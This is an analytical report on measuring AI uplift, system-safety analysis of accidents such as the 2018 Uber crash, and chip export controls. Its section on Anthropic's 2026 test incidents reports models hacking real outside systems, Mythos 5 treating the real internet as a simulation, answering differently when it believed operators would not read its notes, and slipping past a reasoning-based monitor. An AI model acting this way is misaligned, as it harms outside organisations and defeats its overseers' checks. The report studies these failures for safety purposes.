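METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran its trial on people with far more expertise. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 programmers working on large, mature projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task, with equal odds. When AI was allowed, the programmers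 mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%.

This trial had no arm in which the model worked alone. Participants could also ignore the AI whenever they liked, so the trial measured the effect of being allowed to use it. This makes the slowdown more surprising, since participants could have stopped using a tool they knew was wasting their time. Misplaced confidence is probably part of the explanation. The researchers examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five, including over-optimism, the programmers' deep knowledge of the code, and unreliable suggestions. The programmers accepted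 fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

Starting in August 2025, METR repeated its trial with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten programmers who returned from the first trial (from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 newcomers (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable because people increasingly refused to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to risk doing without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably added to the problem. METR thinks the true time saving was probably larger than it measured.

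People's own reports are poor evidence of how much AI helps them work, given that the programmers of 2025 felt faster while they were getting slower. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed, reported the smallest gains in the value of their work of any group surveyed.

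METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) uses a design that avoids some of this. All participants had the same task, speeding up a script for fine-tuning a model, and eight hours of active work to do it. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable users needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus users reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study is a pilot with one task, and everyone had AI, so its result cannot be compared directly with the 19% slowdown. But it suggests that a better model helps a good deal even when a person still does part of the work.

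### Novices in a laboratory

The worry in biology is that a model might give a beginner the skills of a trained virologist. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such scores translate into laboratory work. Active Site, a research organization in Massachusetts, ran the trial between June and August 2025.

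The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Over 39 four-hour sessions they worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Because the control group could also use the internet, the comparison measures marginal risk, at least for people like these.

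Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI cutting the chance of success to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. On the core task that people completed most often, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

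This result is reassuring about large effects in mid-2025, but much less so about moderate ones. Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial, wrote for METR (2026) that the result surprised most domain experts and led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat.

People do far better with AI when the task stays on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people without scientific training answered written biology questions, and 47 people with technical backgrounds did programming tasks in biology. Novices with models were about four times as accurate as those without, though they often did worse than the models alone. The obvious explanation for the contrast with laboratory work is that such work needs practised manual skill, which a chatbot can't provide.

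That explanation is incomplete. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, covers the participants' conversations with the models. It was published in November 2026 for the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the research institute RAND. The models had frequently given incorrect advice. Stronger models from 2026 gave more accurate advice when tested, but the test was not a trial with people at the bench. The 2025 success rates can't be taken as an estimate for the models of late 2026.

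### Bad questions, lost answers and missing hands

These trials show three different reasons why a good model may do little for its user.

Users may leave out symptoms or not know which details matter. In the laboratory trial, 40% of participants with AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the model identify what had gone wrong. Training users can reduce this problem, as can a model that prompts them for missing details.

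They may also get a good answer and not use it. Bean's participants often did this, understandably, since the models usually offered several possibilities and some were wrong. The Lieber Institute's *Military AI as Sociotechnical Systems* (2025) describes a similar mistake aboard the cruiser USS Vincennes in 1988. The ship's equipment correctly showed that an approaching aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian signal. Crew members reported that it was descending and sending a military one, and the captain shot down an airliner with 290 people aboard. The display showed altitude but not how fast it was changing, so the crew had to work that out during a battle. An engineer had suggested adding the rate of change to the display. The way a screen presents a correct output can therefore keep it from reaching the person who needs it, and more training may not be the best remedy.

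A task may also need something the model cannot supply. Laboratory work needs steady hands, equipment and time. The tasks METR's programmers worked on needed unwritten knowledge, gained over years, of what a project's other contributors would accept.

The remedies differ, so it is worth finding out which of these is at work. A success rate can help if it is broken into stages:

P(success) = P(good advice) × P(used | good advice) × P(works | used)

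This leaves out people who succeed without good advice, but it is enough to show where the losses occur. Bad questions lower the first factor, lost answers lower the second, and a lack of people to do the work lowers the third. The first factor is also low when the model doesn't know the answer. That seems to have happened often in the laboratory trial, so part of the apparent gap between the model and its users arose because the model knew less than its benchmark scores suggested, and better users could not have closed that part.

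### Five abstraction traps

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, a 2019 paper by the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and four colleagues, describes five "abstraction traps", which are mistakes that come from drawing the boundary of a problem too tightly. The paper is about computer scientists who try to make algorithms fair, such as the ones that estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, but most of the traps fit these trials well too.

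The framing trap is the mistake of leaving out part of the system in which a property, such as fairness, has to hold. A fair risk score does not produce fair sentences if judges follow it for some defendants and override it for others. Bean and colleagues came close to measuring the effect of this mistake. In their study, language models alone identified medical conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using the models identified them in less than 34.5%.

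The portability trap is moving a solution from one social setting to another and assuming it will work as before. Becker and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which AI cut the time needed to write a very basic web server by 56%. In their own study, participants worked on mature projects averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and AI slowed them down.

The formalism trap is using a formula in place of an idea that people define through argument and judgement. Selbst and colleagues were writing about fairness, but "good code" is a similar idea. Programmers usually score agents by whether their code changes pass automated tests. According to a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed.

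New technology also changes the social system it enters, and overlooking this is called the ripple effect trap. METR's second programmer trial is a good example. AI had changed which tasks people were willing to do by hand, and this damaged the experiment meant to measure AI's effect.

Finally, the solutionism trap is the failure to consider that the best answer may not involve technology. The evidence for this trap is thinner. Bean's control group did at least as well without an assigned chatbot, and both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. But YouTube is also technology, so this example fits the trap only loosely.

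The traps are a useful list of places to look for omissions, but they don't show how much an omission affects the results. In *InfoOrgBench*, leaving out the harness would have made a difference of less than a point on average. All analysis leaves things out, and a researcher who has checked that an omission changes little has not fallen into a trap.

### How fast the gap might close

A trial gives a result for particular models and people at one time, and four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Righetti proposes running such trials perhaps twice a year to check whether cheaper tests still predict anything. This seems sensible for models that a developer can restrict later, but less reassuring for models that anyone can download, because nobody can recall those when the results arrive.

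Trials also provide little evidence about what happens as models need less help. An agent with access to a patient's records doesn't depend on the patient to mention an old heart condition, and an agent that edits code directly doesn't need anyone to copy its answer correctly. The first two factors in the formula could therefore rise quickly for work on a computer, while the third would rise more slowly where someone still has to do lab work by hand.

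There are signs of this in paid office work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the share of freelance projects on which an AI agent's work was at least as good as a human's. The best agent managed 2.5% when the test first appeared, and Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%. The newer agents also had stronger scaffolding, so the improvement did not come from the models alone. Claude Fable 5 still fell short of the human's work on about 84% of projects, so removing the user does not remove every reason for failure.

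Removing people may also let more errors through. METR's programmers rejected most of the suggestions they received, which slowed them down, but some of the rejected code would have been bad. An agent working alone saves that time, but nobody screens its code. Trials that compare people with and without AI don't measure this trade-off. To measure it, researchers would need a third arm in which the agent does the whole job and somebody independent judges the result.

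Nearly all of these trials also study one person using one tool. The laboratory participants worked alone, and the researchers blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask for help. This kept outside help from affecting the results, but a real laboratory has colleagues at the next bench, and a hospital has nurses who read the alerts. In a Swedish mammography trial, for instance, radiologists used AI within a screening programme and detected more cancers. Colleagues can catch a model's mistakes or pass them on, and a trial of isolated users cannot measure how often they do either.

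## How organizations cause and prevent AI accidents

A hospital where somebody reads the chatbot's alerts at once is safer than one where alerts go unread until morning, even if both run the same software. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries have studied such differences for decades, in a field called system safety. Their central claim is that safety depends on the whole arrangement that keeps a hazardous process within limits, so an accident can happen even when every part works as designed.

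The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen gave an influential account of how organizations cause accidents in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He described a hierarchy with legislators and regulators at the top, company managers in the middle, and the staff and the hazardous process at the bottom. Instructions pass down, and information about actual conditions should pass up. Competition pushes managers to cut costs, and workers look for easier ways to do their jobs. Each saving or shortcut may make sense to the person who makes it, but together they move the work towards the limit of what is safe, and nobody sees their combined effect. Eventually an ordinary slip causes an accident. Punishing the person who made it does little good, because another slip would have caused an accident sooner or later.

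Nancy Leveson, an American engineer, treats safety as a problem of control. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) contrasts her approach with methods dating from the 1940s, which trace accidents to a chain of broken parts and human errors. Those methods became less adequate as machines used more software, which can follow its specification exactly and still cause an accident in a situation its designers never considered.

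System safety researchers call safety an "emergent" property. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unsafe at any AUC* that such a property is simple to describe for the whole system but needlessly complicated to describe in terms of its parts. A traffic jam is an example. This doesn't make the parts irrelevant, and Kroll and colleagues accept that good test results for a model are necessary for safety.

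### Analysing the hospital chatbot

Leveson and John Thomas turned this view into System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards. The hospital's symptom-checking chatbot is simple enough to show how the method works.

The analyst starts with losses, which are harms to something people value. For example, a patient might die of a treatable condition, or overcrowding in the emergency department might make patients' care worse.

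A hazard is a state of the system that could lead to a loss. Here H1 is that someone with an emergency is not on the way to care, and H2 is that more people are waiting than the staff can assess. The analyst also draws a boundary around what the hospital can control, which includes its staff rota and alert settings but not the ambulance service.

The next step is to draw a diagram of who or what controls what. A controller may be a person, a program or an organization. It has a way of choosing actions and a picture of what it controls. Leveson calls this picture a process model. Control actions go down the diagram and feedback goes up. The managers set the nurses' rota, the nurses telephone patients, and the chatbot gives patients advice. The nurses get their feedback through the alerts. Suppose the managers' only feedback is a monthly count of alerts sent.

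The analyst then lists the control actions that could produce a hazard, including actions that somebody fails to take or takes at the wrong time.

| Controller | Control action | What goes wrong | Context | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Advice to rest at home | It appears when it should not | The patient is having a heart attack | H1 |
| Chatbot | Advice to come in | It appears too readily | Thousands of users have minor complaints | H2 |
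| Nurse | Telephone call | It comes hours late | The alert is urgent and the patient is still at home | H1 |
| Managers | Closing the telephone advice line | They do it too early | Nobody reads alerts at night | H1 |

Finally, the analyst looks for ways each of these could happen. The late telephone call, for instance, could happen even if nothing breaks and everybody follows the rules. At three in the morning the chatbot correctly flags a man's chest pain, and the alert reaches the inbox within a second, as the vendor's contract requires, but the nurse doesn't read it until her shift starts at seven. The managers believe the alerts work at night because they see how many the system sends but never how soon anybody responds. The analyst can now write a safety requirement, for example that the system must ring the doctor on call if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert within five minutes.

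No test of the model would have led to that requirement. But STPA doesn't estimate probabilities, so the hospital can't use it to decide whether to spend money on night staff or on a better model. The result also depends on what the analysts think to put in the diagram. Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on three AI systems, one of them a Dutch program for predicting sepsis in premature babies, and found that the steps needed only a few changes. They were judging their own experience, with comments from four people who tried an early version of their guide. This is decent evidence that people can use STPA on AI, but it doesn't show that STPA finds more real hazards than other methods.

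### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, spent 20 months on the case. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is detailed enough to compare what an analyst would learn by stopping at each level of analysis.

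The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 miles an hour. The log records how the perception software classified her after that and where it predicted she would go.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
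| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary and along the next lane by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. As a result, it did not recognize an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact.

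Even then it did not brake hard. Uber had added a one-second pause before emergency braking because false alarms could make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the software gave her no signal that it had begun. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision altogether. Hard braking could no longer prevent it, so the software sounded an alert and started to slow the car gently 0.2 seconds before the impact. The car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

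The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, although one could call the misclassification a failure. The pause, the discarded record and the limit on braking all worked as Uber's engineers had designed them, but the design was wrong for that road.

The next level is the car itself, which Volvo had built with its own emergency braking. Uber switched this off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for which system's commands took priority. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking on, using 20 variations of the woman's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an obvious interest in the result, but in a British research centre's test with a dummy, the standard car also either stopped in time or slowed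 considerably.

The operator had been streaming a television show. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to begin evasive action. An analyst who considered only her behavior would probably recommend replacing her with someone more careful.

But she had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving, and people are bad at watching a machine that seldom goes wrong. Psychologists call this automation complacency, and it gets worse as the machine gets better. If the software mishandles a share m of dangerous situations, and the operator misses a share a of those, then the share that neither handles is

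m × a

In a made-up example, better software cuts m from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, while the operator's growing boredom raises a from 5% to 50%. The product of m and a stays at 1 in 2,000, so the better software has not improved safety.

An analyst who looks at the company can see why a was likely to be high. About five months before the crash, Uber cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Supervisors rarely checked the recordings from the cameras pointed at operators. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones in the ten months to February 2018, so the company knew that this happened. Uber had no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. Nobody at Uber was responsible for noticing that the engineers who designed the one-second pause were relying on the operator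 to pay attention while the operator was relying on the car to drive competently.

Arizona did not require companies to have a safety plan before testing a self-driving car with a person inside. Federal guidance was voluntary. By the time of the investigators' report, 16 developers had sent the federal regulator a safety self-assessment, while 62 held testing permits in California alone. The city had laid decorative brick that looked like a footpath on the central strip, although there were signs against crossing. The woman was crossing illegally, and her blood contained a high level of methamphetamine.

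The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. That ranking can mislead because any one of several changes could have prevented the death. Either an attentive operator or Volvo's braking would probably have prevented it, and Uber's own simulation suggests that the software it was using six months later would have too. It therefore makes little sense to divide responsibility for the death into percentages that add up to 100. Uber's decisions stand out because they explain why so many protections were missing on the same night.

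Uber's crash record would not have revealed much of this. Its cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of these another vehicle had hit the Uber car. The fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. But American drivers cover tens of millions of miles for every road death, so half a million miles without one is very weak evidence of safety. An inspector would have learned more by asking who was reviewing the camera recordings.

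When Uber resumed testing nine months later, each car had two operators, Volvo's braking stayed on, and a new camera sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the driver looked away. The company also created a safety department independent of its developers. The NTSB thought the organizational changes might bring the greatest long-term benefit. This is plausible, but Uber was then driving only a one-mile loop at up to 25 miles an hour, which was far too little driving to test the claim.

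### Older disasters

Uber knew before the crash that some of its operators used their phones. Kroll and colleagues, writing about older disasters, argue that apparent freak accidents usually involve risks that somebody already knew about. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, some people at NASA and its contractors knew that a rubber seal could fail in the cold. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that NASA had gradually come to accept warning signs as normal. In the 1980s, a hospital radiation machine called the Therac-25 injured and killed patients while operators and regulators discounted the reports because they were overconfident in its design.

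Kroll and colleagues consider one lesson about how organizations perceive risk still unlearned. Managers often multiply the small failure probabilities of separate parts, some of them supplied by the manufacturer, and get a reassuringly small number. The calculation is right only if the parts fail independently and somebody maintains them. In Tempe, the operator's attention depended on how well the software usually drove, so multiplying the operator's failure rate by the software's would have underestimated the chance of both failing together.

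Safety work costs money and delays products, so people under commercial pressure may skip it or do it superficially. For example, Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem on its 737 MAX was safe because it had worked in a military tanker. But the MAX version differed in important ways, and nobody told the pilots. Fatal crashes followed, and the fleet was grounded for more than a year.

Their AI example is a program that American health providers used to choose which patients should get extra care. It used the cost of a patient's past treatment to measure how ill the patient was. Less had been spent on Black patients for equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias and still missed this.

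Kroll and colleagues recommend senior safety posts, honest reviews after near misses, and a culture that tolerates "curmudgeons" who constantly look for problems. These sound like good ideas, but the evidence for them comes mostly from studying disasters. Kroll and colleagues also say that relentless rushing and a reluctance to hear bad news are widespread in information technology, so most organizations with those habits must be avoiding disaster, at least for a while. To learn how much the habits raise the risk, researchers would have to compare organizations that had accidents with similar ones that did not.

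They also reject questions about risk "from AI" in itself, arguing that such questions distract from how components interact. This goes too far, because a model's own tendencies are part of that interaction, and events in 2026 showed how much those tendencies can matter.

### The 2026 test incidents

AI developers test whether new models can break into computers, usually in sealed simulations with fictional targets. In four incidents in 2026, Anthropic's models reached the real internet during such tests and gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems. Anthropic published its main analysis in September as *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

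The immediate cause was a misconfiguration. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside partner that built the tests left the internet connection open. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but not which systems were off limits. It had also turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking, to measure what the models could do without them. Anthropic believes none of this would have happened in a properly sealed environment.

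The analysis also has to account for differences in how the models behaved. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and carried on. An unreleased research model stopped when it realized that its target was real, although it usually continued when Anthropic replayed the same situation.

Anthropic was most worried by Claude Mythos 5, which kept describing the real internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. Anthropic showed the same evidence to fresh copies of the model, one piece at a time, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly identified only about 1% as real. Anthropic also replayed the point where the model was about to commit to its most harmful plan, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged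 that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays either way. It abandoned the plan only when told unambiguously that it was dealing with the live internet. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased and that it had pursued its task recklessly.

Anthropic then ran several models through a simulated version of the test. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, the later Mythos 5.1 in 33%, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 12%. These rates probably overstate how often the models would do this in ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Also, a model that believed it was in a simulation was correct this time. Still, the differences between models are large. Predicting the harm required considering both the model and the test environment, since changing either would have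 changed its probability.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had relied largely on one layer of defence when testing its models, the configuration of the test environment. It generally reviewed only a sample of test records, after the tests had ended. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest of those three incidents to April. Anthropic found them in July, when it searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed a similar event. In August it found a fourth incident, from January.

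Some kinds of extra monitoring might not have helped. Anthropic tested one of its newer monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, and it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The monitor was a model that read Mythos 5's reasoning, including the repeated claim that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. As with the car and its operator, the monitor was a weaker protection when the model had already failed.

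Anthropic's own choices probably also made the model more reckless. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first practised on tasks that rewarded it for stopping at a legitimate obstacle. The second was trained without those tasks and also learned to ask fewer unnecessary questions. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, by a margin that could have been chance, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks that dropping those tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's behaviour. The decision closely fits Rasmussen's description, because a concession to usability that looked reasonable moved the work nearer to the limit of safe operation.

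Quality control of training also mattered. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing new training tasks faster than it could check them, and reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed tasks as false alarms. To test the effect of such flaws, Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that models had cheated on or could cheat on. In a simplified simulation of the OpenAI incident, a model trained this way attacked an outside company in 38% of runs, while none of eight ordinary models did. This is better evidence that an organization's routines affect safety than most accident investigations can offer, because Anthropic changed the training on purpose and measured the result.

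Anthropic now asks its testing partners to check before every test that the environment is sealed, confirm that the exercise has a solution, state limits as instructions, and run a live monitor that can end the test. In STPA terms, these measures supply constraints and feedback that were missing. Anthropic's own new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in the old records, but this was an easy test because engineers built them after the incidents.

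Most of this evidence comes from the company under investigation, whereas the NTSB had no stake in Uber. METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to the records and Anthropic's staff.

### Whether the organization's faults excuse the model

In its first account, in July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The company said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible, in keeping with what engineers call a blameless review.

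Blaming an organization for an AI accident can divert attention from faults in the model, just as blaming "driver error" can divert attention from faults in a company. If the configuration was at fault, the company can correct it and go on selling the same model. But if the model itself has dangerous tendencies, they remain in the weights wherever customers install them.

This happened to some extent. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they said they believed. The misconfiguration had seemed like a complete explanation, and the models' own accounts fitted it.

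Defenders of organizational analysis reply that a full analysis includes the model. In STPA terms, Mythos 5 was a controller with a false picture of its surroundings and a bad way of choosing actions. The analyst has to ask why its training produced those faults and why the company's tests did not detect them. On this view, the July account was wrong to end its analysis so early. The September account is more critical of the model. It is also more critical of the company, because it includes the choice between the two versions.

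The case for blameless reviews does not extend to models. Reviewers spare staff from blame because people who fear punishment hide their mistakes. They have no similar reason to give a model's explanation the benefit of the doubt. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 at various points in the record, 13% of the model's answers acknowledged possible real-world harm. The share was 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators would not read.

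A company can just as easily make the opposite excuse, blaming a rogue model when it failed to seal the environment. The way to guard against both excuses is to ask what a different model would have done in the same environment, and what the same model would have done in a sealed one. In the Mythos 5 incident, either change would probably have prevented the harm. Sealing a test environment is quicker and helps with every model tested there. Training a model to stop when it should takes longer and is less certain to work, but it also protects people whose systems Anthropic will never configure.

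## What counting chips shows and misses

An outsider can learn little about a company's safety habits without access to its staff and records. Chips are easier to study because they are physical objects in large buildings, and anyone who knows how many there are can work out how much computation they could do. Many judgements about national strength in AI, and the United States' export controls, therefore start from a count of chips.

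*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the case for controlling AI through its hardware. Data, algorithms and trained models are hard to control because people can copy them. Chips are easier to control, partly because large AI projects need thousands of them and a lot of electricity, which lets outsiders detect the projects. Sellers can also withhold chips, their performance is easy to measure and report, and a handful of firms dominate the key steps in making them. Governments could use these properties to see who is building advanced AI, influence who gets to build it, and enforce rules.

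This is mainly an argument about where to intervene. A customs officer can stop a shipment of chips without knowing how the buyer would use them, but a forecaster needs to know that. Sastry and colleagues accept that compute alone does not determine what AI can do. They also list things that could undermine controls, including better algorithms, small specialized models with dangerous abilities, and buyers who evade the rules or develop their own chips.

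### How the argument has fared since 2024

Efforts to detect AI data centres have gone well. The research institute Epoch AI has used satellite pictures to follow the construction of a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, run by Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. The timeline in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) starts with land clearing in October 2023. Analysts judged that the first building was working by June 2025, partly because the fans on its cooling towers left coloured smears in the image. By August 2026 they estimated that the site could do as many operations per second as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which first shipped in 2022. That is 7% of the estimated capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

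But the pictures show cooling equipment, so analysts have to infer the number of chips from that equipment, company statements and a reported figure for how full the racks are. The pictures also don't show what the chips are computing.

Withholding chips has worked less well. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's compute. Huawei also bought roughly $500 million of advanced silicon wafers from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through a shell company.

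Even so, Huawei remains far behind Nvidia. In a 2026 report, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million chips this year against Nvidia's 5.9 million, and that Huawei's chips will supply less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's. Epoch AI attributes much of the gap to export controls. Some of the gap would probably exist without them, since Nvidia was already ahead when the United States first imposed broad controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022.

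### How export rules measure a chip

American export rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Shorter numbers are less precise, but halving the length roughly doubles the processing speed. Multiplying the speed by the bit length stops a chip from getting a higher rating just because its maker quotes the speed for shorter numbers. If the results still differ between formats, the highest one counts.

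An H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations or 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, and both give a TPP of 8,000.

The rules also use performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic silicon in square millimetres. The Ascend 950 has two pieces of logic silicon of about 400 square millimetres each, so its density is about 8,000 ÷ 800 = 10. Without this second measure, a manufacturer could cut a restricted design in half and sell each buyer twice as many chips. Each half would have half the TPP but the same density. The October 2023 rules covered data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if their density was 5.92 or more.

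Neither measure accounts for memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data from its memory. The table combines figures from Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 8,000 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 4.0 |
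| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 8.0 |

The H100 and H200 have the same processor, as do the two versions of the Ascend 950, so TPP cannot distinguish the chips in either pair.

Memory bandwidth matters because a language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one), and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights again. Roughly,

time per token ≥ the larger of 2NB / F and Nb / W

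where N is the number of weights, b the bytes each one takes up, B the number of conversations the chip handles at once, F its operations per second and W its memory bandwidth. The first expression is the time for the arithmetic and the second the time for reading.

For a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each, an H100 needs about 21 milliseconds to read the weights and less than a tenth of a millisecond to do the arithmetic for one conversation, so it spends nearly all its time waiting for memory. One reading can serve many conversations, but the arithmetic takes as long as the reading only when there are about 300 of them. An H200 finishes the reading in 15 milliseconds. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* reports that the H200 produces up to 1.9 times as much text as the H100 with a model of this size. That is more than the faster memory alone would explain, probably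 because the H200 also has more memory and so can handle more conversations at once.

TPP is a better guide when a chip is processing a long question, because the chip can handle many tokens at once and arithmetic takes up more of the time. Huawei sells the 950PR, which has the slower memory, for this work.

TPP also leaves out the links between chips. The largest models don't fit on one chip, so they run on several that have to keep exchanging partial results, and slow links leave those chips idle. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index that accounts for memory and links when measuring how well hardware runs models. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that, on this index, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its raw compute grew 2.6 times.

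### The rules at the end of 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, now takes memory into account. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, officials consider applications to sell a chip to China case by case if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6.5 terabytes per second, as with the H200. Officials presume refusal for chips over either limit, such as the B300, which is over both. Sellers must report the speed of a chip's links, but the policy doesn't limit it.

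The January policy also regulates more than the individual chip. An independent American laboratory must test each shipment, the buyer must screen its own customers, and the total TPP shipped to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers for the same product. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, calculated that this limit would allow up to 850,000 H200s (CNAS, 2026). That many chips would have nearly as much total TPP as Huawei's entire estimated output for 2026, and as much memory bandwidth as about 1.2 million H100s. Actual sales could be lower, depending on which licences officials grant.

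Until November 2026, a Chinese company could also rent restricted chips abroad. BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that export rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A rule that took effect on 19 November narrows this exemption. Exporters need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). By the arithmetic above, that is about 760 H100s or 220 B300s.

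The limit applies to the combined total of data centres that work together as one. The rule also extends licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers. Morrison Foerster's list of the rule's main changes includes no changes to the January policy.

BIS still measures in TPP, but it increasingly applies the measure to a data centre and its customers. A limit on single chips could not have dealt with the renting of chips, because rented chips do not have to enter China.

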